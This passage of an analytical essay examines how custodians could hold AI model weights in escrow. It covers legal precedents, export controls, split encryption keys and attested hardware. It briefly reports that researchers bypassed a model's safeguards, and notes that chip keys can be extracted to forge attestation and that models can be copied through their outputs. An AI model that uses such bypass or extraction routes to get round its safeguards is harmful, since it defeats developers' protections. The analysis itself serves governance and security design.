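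European law also protects companies from claims in European courts for obeying the sanctions, but Russian courts don't accept the sanctions as an excuse and have allowed claimants to collect from money that Euroclear holds in Russia. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, having previously renewed it every six months. The same month, Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18 trillion roubles (roughly $230 billion).

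Euroclear has had little choice but to follow European law, because its head office, its managers and most of the assets are in Europe. It could lose what it has in Russia, but as a Belgian company it could lose its business if it defied the EU. No release clause would have changed this, because a contract can't authorize what the law of the holder's own country forbids.

A state that deposits an asset abroad is also trusting the government of the country where the holder operates, and the laws that government may later pass. The parties can reduce this risk by choosing a country with no stake in their disputes, though a neutral country can change its policy. The holder can reduce its own risk by keeping as little property as possible in any country whose courts might punish it for obeying the law at home.

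### How treaty depositaries handle disputes

States routinely rely on one kind of neutral holder, the treaty depositary. This is a government or an international organization that keeps the original text of a treaty and receives the documents by which countries join or leave it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the depositary's duties.

Article 76 requires the depositary to act impartially, even when it disagrees with a country about how it should do its job. Under Article 77, it checks whether a signature or document is in proper form and tells the country concerned about any problem. It must refer any disagreement with a country about its job to the countries that have signed or joined the treaty or, where appropriate, to the responsible body of an international organization.

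Switzerland is the depositary of the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people in war. In 1989 it received a letter announcing that Palestine would join them. Switzerland could easily check the signature, but only states could join this way, and countries disagreed about whether a Palestinian state existed. Switzerland told the member countries that it was not in a position to decide. It accepted Palestine as a party in 2014, after the UN General Assembly voted to treat Palestine as a non-member observer state.

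Like an escrow agent, the depositary checks the form of a document and leaves any real dispute to others. This works well for treaties because everyone can have a copy of the text and a country can usually follow a treaty's rules while its membership is in doubt. It works less well when only one claimant can have the disputed asset. The gold commission in Brussels acted roughly like a depositary when it referred the Albanian and Italian claims to the three governments, which couldn't settle the matter either.

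### What states should agree before the deposit

An escrow agent or custodian of model weights whose clients are states needs more than a release clause. At a minimum, the states need to consent to a jurisdiction, waive immunity, name who will decide disputes and agree on a default outcome.

**Consent to jurisdiction.** The best time to get a state's consent is when it wants something from the arrangement. Albania signed the postwar agreement that created its right to a share of the gold, and the Allies could have required every country claiming a share to accept the jurisdiction of a court or tribunal over disputes about it. By 1953 Albania had little reason to go before the ICJ, which had already ruled against it over the Corfu Channel. Under the escrow agreement, the agent should consider a state's claim only if the state has accepted the authority of whoever will decide the dispute.

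An escrow agreement can't bind a state that never signed it. The Philippines had no agreement with Merrill Lynch about the Arelma account, and better drafting by the broker would not have changed that. An agent should therefore ask at the start which other states might claim the asset, and either bring them into the agreement or refuse the deposit.

**Waiver of immunity.** A state that agrees to be sued has not necessarily agreed to let a court seize its property. American and British law treat the two separately, and both give extra protection to the property of central banks. The waiver should therefore expressly cover the lawsuit or arbitration, any temporary orders, and enforcement of any judgment or award against the stake. If a central bank or another public body is involved, it should sign the waiver too.

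The escrow agreement should name who will decide a dispute. An arbitral tribunal is usually a better choice than the ICJ, because only states can be parties to ICJ cases and an escrow agent is often a bank or another company. The agreement should also name an outsider to appoint the arbitrators if a state refuses to, and let the case continue if a state stays away. The 1951 agreement did both, and Albania's silence did not delay the arbitration for long.

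But the agreement let the arbitrator decide only who had lost the gold to Germany. The claims based on the Corfu Channel judgment and the confiscated bank had to go to a different court, which turned out to have no power to decide one of them. An agreement covering the stake should give one tribunal the power to decide every signatory's claim to it, whatever the claim is based on.

The default outcome set in 1951 covered only the case where nobody applied to the ICJ. It should also have covered applications that the ICJ dismissed without deciding who was right or did not decide within, say, two years.

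A state that expects to get more from the default than from a ruling has a reason to make the proceedings fail. Suppose the agreement splits the stake equally if there is no decision, and a state has only a one-in-five chance of winning all 2,338.7565 kilograms. Its expected share from a ruling is about 468 kilograms, but it would get 1,169 from a split, so it gains by preventing a ruling. A default that returns the stake to the depositor gives the depositor the same incentive. The agreement can counter this by giving the stake to the other side if a state causes the failure, for example by withdrawing its consent or preventing the tribunal from meeting.

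The states also have to decide how many holders must approve a release. If any two of the three governments could have released the Albanian gold, France could not have blocked a division in the 1950s, but Britain and the United States could have given it all to Britain. A two-out-of-three rule is safer when none of the three holders has a claim of its own. Even then, it works only if the country where the asset is stored lets the holders carry out their decision.

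## What is different about holding AI model weights

In June 2026 the United States unsettled its closest allies by cutting foreigners off from two leading AI models. On June 12, the American developer Anthropic received an order to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees, but did not affect its other models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

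The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and general access returned on July 1. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved it on June 26. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought this did not justify a recall, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also come under pressure through a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

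Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on June 14 that the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026). The G7 summit opened in France the next day amid fears of an American "kill switch", according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). On June 17 President Macron of France called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself (Newsday, 2026). The leaders also discussed getting access through "trusted partners", according to *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (Bloomberg, 2026).

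Using a custodian outside the United States is another possible protection. Suppose a group of French hospitals uses an American developer's model to sort referrals. The developer deposits the weights with a Swiss custodian, and the hospitals are entitled to a copy if the service stops for more than a day. If they had demanded a copy on Monday, June 15, under a form with a ten-business-day objection window, the window would have closed at the end of June, about when the government lifted the controls. The hospitals would then have received a permanent copy for an outage of less than three weeks.

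### Why weights are not like money

If the title company pays the $20,000 to the wrong person, a court can order that person to repay it, and any $20,000 will make up the loss. If the custodian wrongly gives the hospitals the weights, they can delete their copy, but nobody can be sure that they kept no other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he argues that a developer can't revoke or update weights once it has released them, so more capable models become harder to control. Giving a copy to one group of hospitals is much less dangerous than releasing the weights publicly, but a single leak would make them available to anyone.

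The June episode shows why updates matter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Some come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block harmful requests or answers. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic could protect every user at once because it ran the model itself.

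Customers with their own copies could ignore the new classifier and switch off the old ones. A custodian that released the weights behind Fable 5 might therefore be giving them something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to a few trusted partners. The release clause can require the hospitals to run the classifiers, but after an ordinary release the developer can rely only on their promise to do so.

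The developer also keeps its own copy, so it can go on running the model and selling access to it while the custodian freezes the weights and the hospitals have nothing. It therefore loses almost nothing by objecting, however weak its case. By contrast, neither the buyer nor the seller can spend the $20,000 while the title company freezes it, which gives both a reason to settle. Freezing the weights gives the developer nearly everything it would get by winning, even though the custodian appears neutral because it isn't choosing a winner.

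For the same reason, a default outcome that returns the stake to the depositor makes little sense for weights. The developer already has them, so "return" means that the custodian deletes its copy. In escrow, the developer risks losing control over who else has the model, through either a wrongful release or a theft, and every extra copy gives thieves another target.

Weights also lose value much faster than most things in escrow. The Albanian gold was as useful in 1996 as it had been in 1954. According to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, in June 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general ability. If that gap holds, a leading model deposited on January 1 will have a downloadable rival of similar general ability by early May. A six-month arbitration would end after that, and by the end of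 a two-year appeal few people would still want the model.

The four-month figure is a poor guide to specialized models. If the developer had trained the hospitals' model further on the hospitals' records, no public model would replace it so quickly. But for a general model, both the harm from a wrongful release and the benefit of a rightful one shrink over time, because similar models become available for anyone to download.

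Regular deposits slow the escrowed model's loss of value. Codekeeper, an escrow company, copies new versions of its customers' AI systems into escrow every day. A developer in a dispute has a reason to stop sending new versions, and the hospitals could then win the right to an outdated model. The agreement should therefore require the developer to continue deposits until the dispute ends.

Finally, the hospitals couldn't use the weights alone. They would also need enough specialized chips to run the model, software to load it and answer requests, and people to keep it working. They might also need the model's instructions for handling referrals and its connections to their record system. Codekeeper warns that an AI deposit can pass a check of its files and still fail to run, for example because the weights are incomplete. In Codekeeper's most thorough test, engineers rebuild the system from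 the deposit in an isolated environment.

Even a successful test doesn't guarantee that chips will be available on the day of the release. Codekeeper keeps a record of the chip hosting behind a customer's system. That record helps if the model's developer has gone bankrupt, but it may not help in a dispute between governments. If the hospitals planned to rent chips from an American cloud company, a new US government order could stop them from using the weights they had just received.

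### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

Preventing copying makes it harder to be ready for a quick release, but encryption eases this conflict. The developer scrambles the weights with a secret key, a short string of digits, and the file is useless without it. One company can then store the file while another holds the key. The hospitals could also keep the encrypted file in their own data center and test their equipment with a different model. A release would then take seconds, because the custodian would only need to send the key.

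Whoever holds the key still has great power, so the parties may want to divide the key. Cutting it in half works badly, because each half reveals part of it and the key can't be recovered if either half is lost. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, which turns a key into several shares and lets the parties choose how many are needed to recover it.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, say 3, and calculates each holder's share as 7 + 3*x*, where *x* is the holder's number. The shares are 10, 13 and 16, and they lie on a straight line. If holders 1 and 3 combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. One step back from 10 is 7, the key. Holder 1 alone knows only one point, and a line through one point can have any slope, so the key could be anything.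 Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that the size of a share gives no hint. To require three holders, the developer uses a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line.

If the developer, the hospitals and the custodian each held one of these three shares, the arrangement would work like an ordinary escrow. The developer and the hospitals could release the weights together, as they would with a joint instruction. If a ruling favored the hospitals, the custodian would combine its share with theirs. A thief who broke into the custodian's office would get nothing useful. But when the parties disagreed, the custodian would still have to decide whether to use its share, so it would face all the usual problems of an escrow agent.

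Using more holders reduces the power of each. Suppose five custodians in five countries have one share each, and any three can recover the key. A government could neither force nor block a release by giving orders to the custodian on its own territory. Under the unanimity rule for the Albanian gold, by contrast, each of the three governments had a veto. The five custodians could also lose two shares without losing the key. They would still need to agree beforehand on which rulings to follow, because splitting the key only sets how many of them must consent.

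A split key also protects the weights only until the first release. Once the hospitals combine the shares, they have the whole key and can unlock and copy the file as often as they like.

### Releasing the key only to verified hardware

The custodian can keep some control after a release if it sends the key only to a machine that proves what software it is running. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, published an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describe how it works. For the French hospitals, the steps would be roughly these:

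1. The developer and the custodian sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the software allowed to run them. Each approved version has a digital fingerprint, called a measurement.
2. The hospitals start the software in a trusted execution environment, an area that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine. It then asks the custodian's key service for the key.
3. The key service sends back a challenge that works only once. The chip answers with signed evidence of what it is and what software it is running.
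4. The service checks the signatures, whether the evidence is fresh, and whether the fingerprint is on the list. If anything doesn't match, it sends no key.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only that isolated software can read it.
6. The software has to renew its permission on a schedule. If the permission lapses, it must stop running the model and wipe the key.

The last step is the most useful for a disputed release because the custodian could later end the hospitals' access, even though they would run the model on their own machines. This is the closest anyone has come to a release that can be undone. It works only while the hardware prevents anyone from copying the unlocked weights off those machines.

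The standard is still a preview, and its public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in OPAQUE's suite pass, but they confirm only that the program's logic works and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chips that would run a large model. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware.

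The more serious weakness is that an attacker with physical access to a chip could extract its secret key and use it to produce signatures that can't be distinguished from genuine ones. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. The hospitals are unlikely to try one, but a government that badly wanted the weights and had the machines in its own building for months might well succeed.

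The approved software could also be insecure. A fingerprint proves that the hospitals are running the version on the list, but they can still export the weights if that version has a function for it. And a program's report that it has wiped a key doesn't prove that the key is gone from the machine's memory.

Renewals also mean that a custodian can't preserve the status quo by doing nothing. Under the manifest, the hospitals' permission lapses and their model stops unless the custodian renews it. During a dispute, the custodian therefore favors the hospitals each time it renews and the developer each time it refuses. The agreement should specify whether the custodian must keep renewing or stop once it receives an objection. If the agreement leaves renewals to the developer, the developer can still shut down the model in the hospitals' own data center, even though the hospitals paid for an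 escrow.

### What existing arrangements leave open

Microsoft made the best-known promise of this kind in April 2025, when European governments were worried about American cloud services. It said it would keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court required Microsoft to suspend its services in Europe, European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep those services running. Microsoft also promised to fight any government's order to suspend them, and in September 2025 it added that commitment to its contracts with European public bodies.

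It is less clear whether Microsoft has set up the repository. In February 2026 it was still writing that it "will store" the copies. *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, reviewed progress on the April 2025 promises and did not mention the repository. Microsoft may have set it up without announcing it, but a customer that depends on it should ask.

One of the partners is Delos Cloud, which runs a separate cloud for Germany's public sector and is a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement that applies if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* describes the trigger as a non-European government restricting services for specific European customers, whereas Microsoft's original promise mentioned only a court.

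These differences would matter in a dispute. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an export control directive, sent by letter. It came from a non-European government but not a court, and lawyers could argue about whether it was a sanction. If Microsoft received a similar letter, Delos might believe it could use the code while Microsoft, facing penalties at home, disagreed. Microsoft's announcement didn't name anyone to settle such a dispute or make clear whether an independent party would hold the code. If Microsoft holds it, an American order to Microsoft could cover the repository too.

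The promise covers code, which may not include the weights of any AI model. Even for ordinary cloud services, Arvato Systems, a partner in the Delos cloud, called the agreement a theoretical safeguard whose practical conditions nobody had yet defined. It expected moving customers across to be complex and slow, and to leave out some Microsoft services.

Commercial escrow companies come closer to being real custodians. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) lists model weights among the things software escrow can protect. Codekeeper suggests release conditions for AI, such as a price increase above an agreed limit, the withdrawal of a model without enough time to adapt, or a lasting fall in performance below agreed benchmarks. A custodian can easily check a price, but may need an expert to decide whether a model has become worse, because the result depends on the test questions and on how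 the customer was using the model.

Codekeeper's public description doesn't explain what happens after a developer objects to a release. The company also offers to check a customer's request against the agreement before releasing anything. If that means more than checking that the papers are complete, the company would be judging between its own customers. The contract presumably settles this, and a buyer should read that clause first.

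A more basic limit for many customers is that their vendor has no weights to deposit, because it built its product on another company's model. If the French hospitals bought their referral system from a small firm that used Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, the firm could deposit its instructions and settings, but not Fable 5. That deposit would have been useless during the June suspension unless the system could also run on another model.

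*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is for the United States to deposit money, other assets or possibly computing power with a third party, and forfeit the deposit if it broke that promise. The rivals would mainly want the deposit to deter the United States from breaking its promise, whereas the beneficiary of an ordinary escrow wants the deposited property itself.

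They identify three difficulties. If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. The deposit also has to be large enough to deter a country that might gain enormous wealth from AI, and a sum that looks huge now could seem trivial by then. And a country with such powerful AI might take the deposit back by force. For the timing problem, they suggest housing many AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke it.

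The chip proposal would avoid one weakness of weights as a stake, because the United States could not keep a copy of a chip. It would also let the depositor go on using the stake, which would make a long deposit less of a burden. But Patell and Guest don't set out a procedure for a disputed breach. If a rival accused the United States of an attack and the United States denied it, the host would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips. If the host waited for a ruling, the United States would have time to recover the chips, but if it acted at once, it might punish the United States for something it hadn't done. Patell and Guest raise a similar worry about automatic penalties, which a false alarm could set off with disastrous results.

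None of these companies or researchers describes an escrow of model weights between states. Two governments could have arranged one without publishing it, but for now the useful precedents for a dispute between states are those about gold and bank accounts.

### When export law forbids the release

Suppose the service stops, the French hospitals send a proper demand, the developer doesn't object, and the agreement requires the custodian to release the weights. The release may still be illegal if the service stopped because of an order like the one in June. The law that ended foreigners' access to the model would probably also forbid giving them a copy.

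The custodian's location matters a great deal. A custodian in California would have to obey the order, whatever its contract required. The Swiss custodian has a better chance of resisting it, but sending the weights to Switzerland is itself an export, so the developer would have to send them lawfully before any ban. American export rules can also apply to American technology after it has left the country. A Swiss company with no American business could perhaps ignore those rules, but few American developers would trust it with their most valuable secret, and they might face penalties at home if it released the weights.

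Export law can restrict which of the custodian's employees may use the model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, letting a foreign employee use a controlled model can count as an export, and so can letting a company's systems send requests to the model automatically. If a custodian has engineers from several countries, some of them might no longer be allowed to test or run the model.

A cautious developer will therefore want the agreement to make every release subject to export law. The hospitals would then be well protected if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not against the event that worried the G7. They could ask the developer to get an export license in advance, though the government can usually withdraw a license it has granted. They could also insist that the encrypted file and the chips be in France from the start, with enough key shares outside the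 United States to unlock the file. This would make a ban harder to enforce, but the release would still be unlawful for an American developer that took part.

The agreement should at least state what happens if the law forbids a release that the hospitals are otherwise entitled to. A sensible clause would have the custodian tell both sides, keep the weights, apply for a license and suspend every deadline, so that the hospitals don't lose their rights while they wait. Without such a clause, the developer could argue that the demand had expired, or the custodian could resign and delete its copy.

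If the custodian runs the model for the hospitals instead of giving them the weights, it should also know who its users are. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and location. A custodian that had already checked could have kept serving the people the order did not cover.

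## Whether to freeze, follow a ruling or allow limited use of the weights

Suppose the American developer stops serving the French hospitals and accuses them of breaking its terms of use. If they did, they have no right to a copy of the model. The hospitals deny breaking the terms and ask the Swiss custodian for the weights. The developer objects, and the custodian can't tell who is right.

The custodian could freeze the weights until a final order, or hand them over as soon as an arbitrator or judge first rules for the hospitals. It could also give the hospitals limited access in the meantime by running the model for them on machines it controls, without giving them a copy.

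### Freezing

The best argument for freezing is that the custodian can end a freeze later but can't undo a release. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, makes a similar argument about preliminary injunctions, the orders that American judges issue before a trial. Bray argues that their main use is to stop a party from doing something during the lawsuit that would leave the judge without a useful remedy at the end. For example, if a judge lets a company publish a rival's trade secret during the lawsuit, a final order forbidding publication would come too late to protect the secret.

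Bray also distrusts judges' early opinions about who will win, because the judge has seen little of the evidence, the central issue may change as the case develops, and a judge who has announced a view tends to stick to it. A custodian that freezes the weights doesn't need to predict the winner. It treats strong and weak objections alike, which hurts a beneficiary with a good case, but also means that a government or a large customer gains nothing by pressuring the custodian. If rival states have deposited weights with the same company, its reputation for never taking sides may matter more than deciding any one dispute correctly.

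But a freeze isn't neutral. In *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd*, Hoffmann (2009) wrote for the Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, that it is "impossible to stop the world pending trial". After the press reported allegations of a pyramid scheme, a bank wanted to close the accounts of a company that served an investment club. The company obtained an order keeping the accounts open until trial. This forced the bank to keep serving a customer it distrusted and to risk its reputation, even though the order looked like a freeze.

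The Privy Council lifted the order because the company had no arguable claim, so Hoffmann's further remarks were guidance for later cases. The lower courts had disagreed about whether the order required the bank to act or only to refrain from acting. Hoffmann thought the label didn't matter and that a judge should take whichever course seems likely to cause the least irreversible harm.

Keeping things as they are can even destroy a party. In June 1985 a judge in Chicago ordered Hospital Products, which made surgical staplers, to stop selling them directly and keep its American distributor for the time being. That distributor accounted for about 99% of the company's business, but had cancelled orders and left bills unpaid. Hospital Products dismissed its employees and was in receivership within a week of the order. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner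 (1986) upheld a later version of the order. He was skeptical that it had caused the bankruptcy, because the company had never asked the trial judge to lift it. Even so, a ruling in the company's favor two years later could not have restored the business.

A freeze leaves the hospitals without a model while the developer keeps using its own copy. The custodian may still prefer a freeze, because an escrow agent on ordinary terms takes almost no risk by waiting.

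### Following the first ruling

British construction law limits delay differently. Under the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, either side of a building contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who must decide within 28 days of receiving it. The adjudicator can take another 14 days if the party that referred the dispute agrees, and longer if both sides do. The decision binds them until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement finally settles the dispute, so in practice the loser pays before contesting the decision.

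The first court case about these rules, *Macob v Morrison* (1999), concerned a subcontractor that had done groundwork for a shopping development in Wales. The adjudicator told the main contractor to pay the subcontractor £302,366.34 plus tax immediately. The main contractor disputed the decision's validity, but the judge, Dyson, enforced it anyway. If a loser could avoid paying just by challenging the decision, the 28-day limit would achieve very little.

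Construction adjudication is widely used in the UK, with a record 2,264 referrals between May 2023 and April 2024 (Nazzini and Godhe, *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, cited in Construction Briefing, 2025). More usefully for a custodian, most losing parties seem to accept the result. Stephensons' *Construction adjudication in the UK*, which summarizes the same research, reports that 52% of the people surveyed had seen no adjudicated dispute go on to court or arbitration, and another 18% said fewer than 5% did. The specialist court had given only 219 judgments since October 2011, and 77% of the adjudicators' decisions in those cases were fully enforceable.

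These figures show that a quick ruling often ends the dispute, but not that adjudicators are usually right. Some losers presumably give up because contesting the ruling would cost more than the sum at stake, and only the cases somebody thought worth fighting reach court.

For the hospitals, a similar rule would mean that an objection delays action by perhaps six weeks instead of blocking it indefinitely. The custodian would still not have to judge the dispute, and everyone would know in advance when the delay would end. Domain name registrars already do something similar. They carry out a panel's decision after ten business days unless the loser sues.

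The rule is riskier for weights because the developer can't get its secret back, whereas a contractor who wins later can get the money back. Twenty-eight days is also a short time to investigate whether hundreds of doctors broke the terms of use. The rule also needs a tribunal that will decide. The holders of the Albanian gold had promised to follow the International Court of Justice, and when it declined to rule on Italy's claim, they kept the gold for another 42 years.

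### Limited access

Limited access gives the hospitals most of what they need now and keeps the developer's weights secret. Doctors send referrals to the custodian's machines and receive the model's answers. If the developer wins, the custodian switches the service off, and the hospitals have no copy of the weights to return. The hospitals lose some convenience under this arrangement, but if they win, they won't have lost a year's use of the model.

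A custodian could do this today with ordinary servers in a locked building, if both sides trust its staff. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that would require less trust. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. That processor could refuse to run a model without its safeguards and could encrypt the weights before they left the case. If somebody broke into the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

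Petrie and colleagues discuss states. One country could run another's model on such chips and get "irrevocable private black box access", meaning it could use the model in private but not see inside it, copy it or remove its safeguards. Irrevocable access would go too far during a dispute, because the hospitals might lose. But the same chips could require a licence that expires. The tribunal or the custodian should control that licence, since a developer that controlled it could end the access as easily as it ended the original service. The parties also need to watch who issues software updates, because the chips could be set to stop working without an update.

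Nobody has built these chips yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

The developer can fairly object to limited access even if the machines are perfectly secure. Limited access gives the hospitals nearly everything they would get by winning, so they may lose interest in settling, just as the developer does under a freeze. To keep either side from profiting from delay, the hospitals should pay the normal price for the service into a separate account during the dispute, and the tribunal can decide who gets the money.

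### When releasing a copy is worth the risk

The parties can compare these policies using a rule that Posner set out in the surgical stapler case. A judge should grant an interim order if the harm of wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the chance that refusal would be wrong, is greater than the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that granting it would be wrong. Applying this rule to model weights is an inference, and the figures in the example are invented.

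Let *p* be the chance that the release condition was met, so that the hospitals are entitled to their copy. Let *W* be the harm if the custodian releases the weights wrongly, and *D* the harm if it wrongly withholds them until a final order. Withholding is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected harm is *pD*. Releasing is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*. The custodian should release if

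*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*W* + *D*) > *W*, so the condition becomes

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Suppose a wrongful release would do $100 million of harm, and each month without the model costs the hospitals $4 million. If a final order is 12 months away, *D* is $48 million and the threshold is 100/148, or about 0.68. If it is three months away, *D* is $12 million and the threshold rises to 100/112, or about 0.89.

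Now suppose an arbitrator rules for the hospitals, the developer appeals, and the chance that the hospitals are right is 0.8. That chance justifies releasing the weights if the appeal will take a year, but not if it will take three months.

Limited access changes the answer. Suppose it reduces *W* to $10 million, because the weights never leave the custodian, and saves the hospitals 80% of their losses, or $38.4 million over 12 months. Starting limited access is then worthwhile if *p* is above 10/(10 + 38.4), or about 0.21, so the hospitals can have a good case for it even if they are probably wrong.

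Here is the expected harm of each policy, in millions of dollars, when *p* is 0.8:

| Policy | Final order in 12 months | Final order in 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 38.4 | 9.6 |
| Release a copy | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Limited access | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Once limited access is running, the case for releasing a copy becomes much weaker. Over the 12 months, a copy would save the hospitals only the remaining $9.6 million, and a mistaken release would do another $90 million of harm. Moving from limited access to a full release is therefore justified only if *p* is above 90/99.6, or about 0.90. A first ruling that leaves *p* at 0.8 no longer justifies a copy, even with a year to wait, unless the limited access breaks down.

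The formula also assumes that the custodian must choose now between releasing the weights and waiting until the dispute ends. The custodian can often do better by waiting for the next ruling. Suppose it cannot offer limited access, *p* is 0.7, and an arbitrator will rule in two months. The ruling has a three-in-four chance of favoring the hospitals, which would raise *p* to 0.9, and a one-in-four chance of favoring the developer, which would lower *p* to 0.1.

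Since 0.7 is just above the 12-month threshold of 0.68, the custodian would release immediately under the simple rule, at an expected harm of $30 million. If it waits two months and then chooses the best action given the ruling, the expected harm falls to about $14 million. Most of the reduction comes from cases in which the arbitrator would have stopped a mistaken release. Bray makes the same point in urging judges to treat interim orders as open to revision as they learn more.

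### Where the formula misleads

Judges and academics have attacked Posner's formula since it appeared. Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, pointed out that the majority never put a number on any of its variables, and he predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators". Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called the attempt to quantify procedure an abomination. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock objected more mildly that every harm covers a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability, so a single figure is misleading even in theory. Posner had presented the formula as an aid to thinking, not as a new legal standard.

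The criticism is strong here because each side would argue for its own figures. The developer might claim a leak would cost $1 billion and the hospitals lose only $1 million a month, which gives a 12-month threshold of 99%. The hospitals might put the harm of a leak at $20 million and their own losses at $10 million a month, which gives 14%. An arbitrator could spend longer on these numbers than on deciding whether anybody broke the terms of use.

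States would probably disagree even more. In June 2026, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held a workshop on countries' efforts to control their own AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reported that many middle powers and emerging economies worry mainly about depending on foreign technology and see large-scale dangers such as biological attacks as remote. A government with that outlook would call *D* enormous and *W* small, while the developer's home country might say the opposite.

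The parties can avoid part of this argument, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *D*. When they sign the agreement, they could choose the threshold directly, or decide which kind of ruling is enough for each model. Their interests will still be opposed, but they won't yet be in a dispute.

The ratio can change, however. Six months into the 12-month wait, a release could prevent only the remaining $24 million in losses from delay, because it can't recover what the hospitals have already lost. That raises the threshold from 0.68 to 0.81. But the harm from a leak may also have shrunk as rival models caught up. If *W* has fallen to $50 million, the threshold is back at 0.68. An agreement that sets a threshold should therefore also set a date for reviewing it.

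Some harms, such as a missed cancer referral or an attack planned with a stolen model, can't sensibly be priced or compared with a number of software licences. Posner allowed judges to add harm to third parties, so *W* should include harm to the public as well as the developer's lost sales. But Bray notes that even arguments about the public interest usually come from the parties. In a private arbitration between a developer and some hospitals, nobody represents the people a leaked model might hurt.

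If *W* were $10 billion and *D* still $48 million, the custodian would have to be more than 99.5% sure before releasing a copy. Few first rulings could justify that much confidence, and even some final rulings might not. For a model that dangerous, the agreement should promise only limited access and never a copy, even to a beneficiary that wins.

Limited access has its own weaknesses. The hospitals, or someone who stole a doctor's password, could ask the model for help with something dangerous. A user can also train another model on a large number of its answers, which copies some of its ability without touching the weights. If limited access therefore reduced *W* only to $60 million, its threshold would rise from 0.21 to 0.61. The custodian can limit the number of requests and watch for unusual ones, but the hospitals will not want it to read patients' records. Petrie and colleagues' chips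 would keep the access private and could run the safeguards automatically.

Someone could also switch the model off. Patell and Guest's plan, under which the United States would deposit chips abroad and use them remotely, relies on the host country's power to seize the chips. That same power is a danger to hospitals that use a model through a custodian. If a government cut them off halfway through the 12 months, limited access would prevent only 40% of their losses, and its threshold would rise to 0.34. That is still low, so an unreliable service can be worth starting, but the hospitals would be unwise to dismiss the people who used to sort referrals by hand.

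Stanford's workshop found that other countries often don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust they rely on being able to withhold something in return. A foreign government is therefore unlikely to accept limited access on American machines instead of a copy of the weights, though it might accept access on machines in a third country.

### Making the developer pay for a freeze

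A developer that loses nothing by objecting will object whenever it can. Brooks and Schwartz (2005), in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, explain that when rights are uncertain, even an honest party counts the full benefit of what it does but discounts the harm to others by the chance that it was entitled to do it. They see interim orders as a partial remedy, because a party that obtains one may have to reimburse the other side's costs if it loses, and so has a reason to ask only for orders that are worth those costs.

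In escrow, the developer gets the effect of an interim order just by sending an objection, without depositing security. The agreement could require it to deposit security for the hospitals' losses. At $4 million a month, three months' security would be $12 million. A developer that thought it had a 30% chance of being right would expect to lose $8.4 million of that, so it would probably object only if the delay was worth more than that to it. A developer that was 90% confident would expect to lose $1.2 million.

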